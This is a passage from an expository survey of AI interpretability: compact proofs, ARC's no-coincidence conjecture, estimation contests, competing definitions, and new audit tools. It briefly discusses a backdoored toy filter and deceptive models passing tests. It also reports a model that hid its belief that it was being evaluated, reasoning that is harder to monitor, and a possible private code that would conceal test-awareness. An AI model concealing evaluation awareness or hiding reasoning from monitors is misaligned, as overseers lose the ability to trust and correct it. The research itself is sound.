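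In 2024, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and two co-authors worked out a more complete explanation and turned it into a proof. For reorderings of five objects, the proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. A threefold speedup is small, but brute force takes little compute here because there are only 14,400 possible inputs. For the other 55% of networks, the weak bound could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof is too crude.

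### Extracting a program and verifying it

A more ambitious plan is to extract an ordinary program from a network and verify the program instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) mentions work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as finite automata. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state, and a finite automaton does the same with a fixed list of states. Many questions about automata can be answered efficiently. For example, to check whether an automaton accepts any text that contains a certain password, one combines it with a second automaton that recognises such texts and searches the combined automaton for a path to an accepting state.

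In 2024, Eric Michaud and co-authors automated the extraction of programs from small recurrent networks. Their method converts the hidden states into whole numbers or bits and searches for formulas that reproduce how the states change. It found correct programs for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. The networks were much smaller than even the max-of-K transformers.

The main objection to this plan is that a proof about the program applies to the network only if the two agree. Suppose someone extracts the program "allow if a AND b AND NOT c" from the toy filter by studying ordinary requests. A verifier can easily prove that this program never allows an unconfirmed action, but the filter still allows one whenever the code word is present.

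Deciding whether a ReLU network and a program agree on every input is an equivalence query. This problem is co-NP-complete even if the program is another ReLU network. For recurrent networks with exact arithmetic and inputs of any length, no algorithm can decide equivalence in general, because such networks can simulate any computer program.

Testing the program and the network on random inputs doesn't solve the problem either. If they agree on 3 million random inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in a million. If the program never fails, the network then fails on fewer than one in a million inputs. But checking the network's outputs for failures on those 3 million inputs would have supported the same conclusion without extracting a program. The program only helps if someone proves that it is faithful to the network, or deploys it in the network's place.

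Compact proofs already include a proof of faithfulness. In the max-of-K case, the extracted program would be "return the largest number". This program needs no verification, so the proof only has to bound how often the network's output differs from the program's.

### Small errors that add up

An explanation of a network usually leaves small errors that look like noise. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way unless it can show that they cancel. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 errors of size 0.001. If their signs are random, they typically total about 0.1, but without a reason why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 10, which occurs when they all have the same sign.

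Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention table, which is a product of several matrices. Reducing the finished table to its main pattern works well. Reducing each matrix separately would take less computation, and each error is small, but the worst-case bound on the combined error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The resulting proof guarantees practically nothing. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the errors mostly cancel, but the shortcut was meant to avoid that computation.

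Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, the problem will be much worse in deep networks. They consider it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, partly because that depends on whether mechanistic interpretability can scale.

### Heuristic arguments

One response is to accept a weaker standard than proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed using *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection between them. A heuristic argument gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, and further information may change that estimate. In the example above, the estimated total error would be about 0.1.

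Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If N and N + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one N in 190. Summing these chances over all N suggests infinitely many such pairs. The same reasoning about N and N + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs, which is wrong, because one of the two numbers is always even. Pointing out this connection corrects the estimate.

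The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses another example to distinguish such arguments from sampling. Each number below 2³⁰ has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average value. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers have the value +1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.04, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A heuristic argument might start from the assumption that the values are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The checked values are then no evidence about the others, so the estimate is only 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

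The Alignment Research Center calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. This matters for safety because a deceptive model might behave well on every tested input.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic arguments are reliable only if someone could point out a connection whenever the presumption of independence fails badly. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that this is true of mathematics in general. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect there to be a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

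The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, whose gates never map two different inputs to the same output. Such a circuit C maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings, also without repeating an output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. We therefore expect about 2ⁿ such inputs, and the chance of none is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, that is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, such as the one that flips every bit, where the reason is obvious.

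The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept, and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, which V checks. V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Whether an input violates the property then depends only on the scrambled bits. Only 2ⁿ settings of these bits end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of violating settings is therefore about one, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and these circuits may have no further structure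 that distinguishes them from the rest. Pointing out the unused bits should therefore be enough for V to accept, even when the circuit lacks the property.

We can translate safety queries into questions about P. For the toy filter, we can build a circuit that reads an action x and two more four-bit blocks, y and z. If x is unconfirmed and the filter allows it, the circuit changes nothing. Otherwise, it flips every bit of z. The circuit has property P exactly when the filter allows no unconfirmed action. Here it lacks P because the filter allows the unconfirmed action x = 0001, so the circuit leaves z = 0000 unchanged.

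The same construction works for any Boolean circuit, so deciding P is co-NP-hard. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which few computer scientists expect. Allowing V to make mistakes on structured circuits makes the conjecture much weaker.

The Alignment Research Center chose reversible circuits after simpler versions failed. In one version, the task was to explain why an ordinary circuit outputs 1 on every input. But many random circuits compute constant functions, so this is no great coincidence, and V could test a few inputs without any advice.

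Random ReLU networks have a similar problem. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only if one subtracts that amount. They propose networks whose activation functions meet the condition as another setting for the conjecture.

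If the conjecture is true, V would be something like a proof checker for heuristic arguments. The Center hopes that a trained network's good performance, which would be an enormous coincidence in a random network, also has an explanation that an algorithm can use. But the conjecture is about circuits with one particular property. It also implies only that the advice exists, so finding it could still be infeasible, and people might not understand it.

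### What would refute the conjecture

No single circuit can refute the conjecture, because V could have the answer for that circuit built in. A refutation would have to show that every polynomial-time V either fails to accept some circuit with the property or accepts more than 1% of random circuits.

Refuting the conjecture would be very hard. If NP = co-NP, every circuit with the property has a short proof of it, which V can check. The conjecture is then true, as long as at most 1% of random circuits have the property. So, given that condition, a refutation would prove that NP ≠ co-NP, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

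A refutation that relies on an unproved assumption seems more realistic. It would need a family of circuits that have the property but can't be distinguished from random ones even with short advice. Ordinary cryptographic hiding, as in undetectable backdoors, is probably not enough, because someone who hides a structure in a circuit knows a short secret about how they built it, and that secret could serve as the advice.

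The conjecture could also fail for the less interesting reason that random circuits have the property fairly often, and so it would not be a surprising coincidence. Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, writes that the Center would then have to abandon the conjecture, though he thinks this is very unlikely. A clever test based on sampling might instead make the conjecture trivially true, in which case the Center would revise it.

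The Center also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. If the conjecture turned out to be false for a deeper reason than chance, the Center might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

### Estimates against sampling

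The Center also tests its approach by comparing its estimates from a network's weights with estimates from sampling. The results so far depend heavily on the network's shape. For random networks 256 units wide, Wu and colleagues found that their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four.

The first phase of the Center's public contest then used much deeper networks, 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of published entries, helps explain why. Tracking how far activations depart from a bell curve improved the Center's method 46-fold at four layers but only 1.3-fold at 32. The survey doesn't cover the entries at the top of the leaderboard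 because their creators had published nothing.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give the Center's kind of method a better chance, and it worked much better on them. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that ranked about tenth in September 2026 and scored roughly 200 times better than plain sampling. The AI model Claude wrote all of the entry's code under the contestant's direction.

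It is less clear that such entries succeed by explaining the networks. One of 504aldo's largest improvements replaced a compute-heavy calculation with a simple multiple of quantities the method already tracked, using one fitted number per layer. This halved the error, but 504aldo doesn't know why it works. According to the census, multiplying a simpler method's estimates by 0.992 cut its error by a factor of about three in the first phase, and nobody had derived that number. These constants come from measurements on other random networks, so there is little reason to expect them to work for trained ones.

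Trained networks are still the main gap. The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and each training step should come with an update to the estimator's advice that reflects what has changed. The plan follows training because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case.

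Nobody has yet shown how to turn structure picked up during training into useful advice. The Alignment Research Center researcher who set out this plan writes that they do not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

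## Judging whether fast answers amount to interpretability

Most people who ask for an interpretable model want to understand it, and fast answers to precise questions may not give them that understanding. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" covers several different ideas. The strictest is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.

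Barceló and colleagues write that their notion of interpretability is not the definitive one, since most definitions refer to people in a subjective way. They did not try to capture this subjective element. They present their results as a study of how well a formal notion matches common beliefs about a subjective one.

### A tree that nobody can read

A computer can answer questions about a model quickly even when the model is too large for a person to understand. For a decision tree with a billion nodes, it can quickly check sufficient reasons, find minimum changes and count allowed inputs, but a person reading one node per second would need about 32 years to read the whole tree.

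Lipton distinguishes two kinds of simulatability, based on either the size of the whole model or the work needed for a single prediction. The big tree is too large to be simulatable in the first sense but may be in the second, because a balanced tree of that size has paths of only about 30 tests. Lipton concludes that no model class is interpretable in itself, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. People who want simulatable trees therefore have to keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does this by limiting their depth.

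Adding the query "what is the output on x?" would not make the complexity framework capture simulatability, because this query takes polynomial time even for ReLU networks. A language model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion operations per token, which would take a person more than 60,000 years at one operation per second. The query still counts as tractable for the language model, as it does for a decision tree.

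Simulatability doesn't guarantee fast answers either. A person can check a single decision of a perceptron with 50 features by hand, but finding out whether one of those features ever affects a decision can require solving a subset-sum problem.

The best reply to the tree example is that an auditor only needs correct answers about a model and doesn't have to understand it. For example, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system in which experts in a field such as medicine would query a model, receive explanations in their own terms and order corrections, without knowing how AI systems work internally.

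This reply is convincing for questions that someone has thought of. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A monotonicity query about asthma would have revealed the pattern, but only if someone had thought to run it. A doctor reading through a small model might have noticed it by accident.

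An auditor could also run the monotonicity query for every feature. This would take only 100 queries for 100 features, and the results would include asthma. A doctor would still have to recognise that the asthma result, unlike some of the others, makes the model dangerous for deciding whom to treat first. Fast queries can replace much of the browsing, but only for the kinds of surprise that someone has already written a query for.

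### A single model has no complexity

Complexity results apply to classes of models, so "this network is hard to interpret" has no meaning in the theory. One way around this is to put the network in a narrower class. Finding smallest sufficient reasons is Σ2-complete for ReLU networks but easy for perceptrons, and the toy filter is a ReLU network that is equivalent to a perceptron. Similarly, reachability is tractable for networks with few enough undecided units on the allowed inputs. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for more such parameters, which would predict how hard models are to interpret in practice better than worst-case analysis does.

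Another way is to measure the size of the smallest compiled form that supports the query. Unlike complexity, this size is defined for a single network. Computing it exactly may be infeasible, but any such form we find gives an upper bound.

### The choice of queries

Some queries can be answered more efficiently for perceptrons than for decision diagrams, and others less efficiently. Barceló and colleagues list this dependence on queries as a limitation and leave it to future research to find a notion of interpretability that doesn't refer to particular queries.

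A query is never easier to answer for ReLU networks than for perceptrons or decision diagrams, as long as it concerns only the function that a model computes. A program can translate any perceptron or decision diagram into an equivalent ReLU network of similar size, so a polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks would also give one for the simpler classes. The choice of query can change only the order among the simpler classes.

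But this argument has little to do with understanding. It applies whenever one class can express everything another can at a similar size, so the ranking partly measures how much a class can express compactly.

It seems right that the rest of the ranking depends on the queries, because people want different things from a model. But a developer could choose queries that make a favoured model look good. An auditor can reduce this risk by fixing the list of queries before seeing the model.

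### Polynomial time at a trillion parameters

Suppose a model has n = 10¹² parameters and a computer performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. An algorithm that takes n steps finishes in a microsecond, and one that takes n² steps needs about 12 days. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs about 30 billion years, although the query would still count as tractable.

Even an exponent of 3 is too large here, so it isn't enough to defend polynomial time with the common argument that algorithms for natural problems usually turn out to have small exponents. A better reply is that the definition doesn't require polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues allow any two complexity classes, one strictly inside the other, so one could compare queries that take nearly linear time with queries that need quadratic time. Proving such fine lower bounds is difficult, however, and usually requires assumptions stronger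 than P ≠ NP. Gross and colleagues avoided the problem by counting the operations in their proofs.

A tractability result becomes less useful as models grow, unless the running time has a small exponent, but a hardness result is no less concerning for a larger model, with the usual caveat that it describes the worst case.

### Interpretability as prediction by a user

Three recent papers define interpretability in other ways. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call their criterion *inference equivariance*. A function m is interpretable for a user who reasons according to a function h if some translation τ into the user's terms satisfies

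τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

A model is interpretable to a user when translating its output gives the same result as translating its input and letting the user work out the answer. Any function is interpretable in principle, for a suitable user. Interpretability is also a matter of degree, since the two results may match on only some inputs. A user who believes the toy filter follows its public policy predicts nine of the 16 outputs correctly, and one who also knows about the code word predicts all 16.

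The clause-counting network is interpretable in this sense but not tractable. A user who knows the formula can predict the output for any true-or-false assignment, but reachability is still NP-hard for such networks. Conversely, algorithms can quickly answer many queries about a billion-node tree with no pattern in its leaves, but nobody could predict the tree's outputs without looking them up.

Checking this definition is itself an equivalence query between the model and the user's rule, and comparing the two row by row takes exponential time. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a shorter check exists exactly when a smaller set of concepts contains all the information relevant to the output and the translation preserves those concepts' meaning.

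The condition about the smaller set is weak because the output itself could be the only concept. It would then still be necessary to show that the model's "allow" means the same as the user's "allow", which is the original problem. With more natural concepts, the check covers only the step from concepts to output, and the part of the network that computes the concepts remains unexplained. Alternatively, if the model and the user's rule are both compiled into ordered decision diagrams with the same test order, an algorithm can compare them in polynomial time without any intermediate concepts.

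### Interpretability as a set of symmetries

The same group's next paper treats prediction as essential but not sufficient. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, add three conditions, which they express as symmetries, or transformations that preserve structure:

- The model keeps only the information that the task requires.
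- Its variables mean the same as the user's concepts.
- It comes from a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models for someone who thinks in linear terms.

A perceptron with a few dozen well-named features can meet all these conditions, although counting its allowed inputs is #P-complete. The compiled digit networks of Shi and colleagues support fast counting but would probably fail the conditions, because their tests concern individual pixels and few people can reason with a diagram that has tens of thousands of edges.

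The condition about meaning exposes a gap in the query-based proposal. Suppose the toy filter's documentation misleadingly describes d as "priority request". An algorithm correctly reports that unconfirmed actions get through whenever d = 1, and an auditor concludes that the filter makes sensible exceptions for urgent work. No query about the filter's function can correct this mistake, because the function doesn't specify what d represents.

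### Interpretability as statistical inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

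The paper therefore treats an explanation as an estimate that could be wrong. An explanation e is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that people use to answer queries about the network. Some of these queries are about interventions, such as what the network would output if someone forced a hidden unit to a certain value. The error of an explanation is

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer from e),

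where D measures how far apart two answers are and the average is over queries q drawn from a chosen distribution. The task is *identifiable* if a single explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

Of the three rivals, this one is closest to the query-based proposal, because in both, an explanation is good or bad only relative to chosen queries. But it allows a small average error and sets no limit on running time. A network circuit that predicts the results of most sampled interventions would count as a good explanation, even if nobody could use it to prove anything about all inputs. Conversely, a compiled digit network gives exact answers about inputs and outputs but none about interventions on hidden units, because compilation removes those units.

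The two approaches also favour different numbers of queries. Fast answers are easier to provide when there are fewer queries, and a table is enough for a short list. But if some explanation answers every query exactly, removing queries may leave more explanations that fit perfectly, and never fewer. In the two-neuron version of the toy filter, for example, neurons p and q each explain why the filter allowed the input a = b = d = 1, c = 0. Telling them apart requires another query, with d = 0.

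Such ties don't affect the answer to a safety query about outputs, since all exact explanations give the same one. But they matter a great deal to someone who wants to repair the network, because removing p would leave the backdoor in place.

### Four things to ask of an explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have no agreed way to judge explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a long list of virtues from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity, accuracy on new data and being *hard to vary*, which means that small changes to the explanation make it worse. The query-based proposal leads to a shorter test. Like a compiled form, an explanation takes work to find, but people can then use it for many questions. We can therefore judge it by which queries it makes tractable, how large it is, what certifies that it matches the model, and how much work it took to find.

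| | Network circuit | Sparse autoencoder's feature list | Compact proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries it helps with | Behaviour on the tested inputs or region | Which features are active on a given input? | At least how accurate is the model over all inputs? |
| Size | About 16 of 34 neurons in the digit network | Usually many more features than the activations have dimensions | 2²¹ to 2²⁵ operations for the max-of-4 models, compared with 2⁴⁷ for brute force |
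| Certificate | Usually tests on samples; sometimes a verifier's proof for a small region | Low average reconstruction error on samples | The proof itself |
| Cost of finding it | About 10 minutes with a verifier for the digit network | Training another network on the model's activations | Working out how a one-layer model finds the largest number |

A network circuit is itself a neural network, so it makes queries easier mainly by being smaller. Going from 34 neurons to 16 reduces the number of possible activation patterns from about 17 billion to about 65,000. An answer about the circuit carries over to the full model only inside the certified region, and only if it holds by a margin larger than the certificate's tolerance δ. For example, if the circuit's score for the correct class stays more than δ above a required minimum throughout that region, the full model's score also stays above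 that minimum there.

The feature list does worst on this test. It describes what the activations contain but not what later layers do with them, so it doesn't help prove anything about outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that some features have little effect on the model's performance and that researchers tend to enlarge the list without clear justification. They favour measuring simplicity by the length of the whole description instead of the number of active features. This discourages splitting one feature into many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work that found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. The main advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can be applied to large models. Barez and colleagues report that researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

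Compact proofs provide the best certificate, but each proof covers only one query about a tiny model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call them a gold standard for evaluating explanations, although scaling them up remains an open problem.

The test also distinguishes understanding a model's parts from answering safety questions about the model efficiently. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Much of the field had concluded from early image models that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata attributes most of that evidence to weak tools and problems with the models' architecture. In the last layer of one such model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but after ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% were.

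If this working hypothesis is right, explanations of large models could become much easier to find, especially if AI agents run the experiments. The other three criteria would benefit less. A description of every neuron is about as large as the network, and someone would have to show that each description holds on unusual inputs. The descriptions also wouldn't make queries tractable in general, since some queries about the clause-counting network are intractable even though each of its units has a clear meaning.

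### The turn to practical tools

Leading laboratories have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new methods only if those fail.

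Some of the new tools describe a model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other produces a reconstruction of the activation from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

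During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods. In a benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with access to the descriptions than without it.

One reason to use such tools is that nothing certified is available at this scale. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unlike a formal query, a text description can also mention something nobody thought to ask about, as happened in the audit.

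One reason not to rely on these tools is that, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state, training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or interpretable. Good reconstruction shows that the text contains information about the activation, but not that an English reader would take the same information from it. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a remark about the weather means that the model is treating its input as a likely test. Descriptions became more informative during training, which is evidence against an extreme version of this but doesn't show that any particular description is faithful.

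Simpler tools have related problems. The Jacobian lens reads out words for the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data and then filters out spurious words. It detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but the need for a filter shows that plausible output can be wrong. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks mechanistic interpretability poses for AI safety.

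How much an auditor can trust an uncertified tool depends on the form of the query. If the tool finds an input on which the model misbehaves, its reliability hardly matters, because the auditor can confirm the misbehavior by running the model on that input. Problems in NP have the same structure, in that a proposed solution can be checked efficiently no matter where it came from. If the tool finds nothing, the auditor has no similar way to check that no such input exists. A negative result is evidence only to the extent that the tool has found comparable problems in other models, and problems that researchers planted for a benchmark may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

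A statement such as "the model believed that it was being tested" is harder to check than a bad output, because no single run can confirm it. Researchers can weaken the activations that supposedly represent the belief and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also apply the same tool to networks with randomised weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. With 20 randomised networks, a result that beats all of them would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. If the tool describes the randomised networks just as convincingly, its description of the real model is not evidence of what that model believed.
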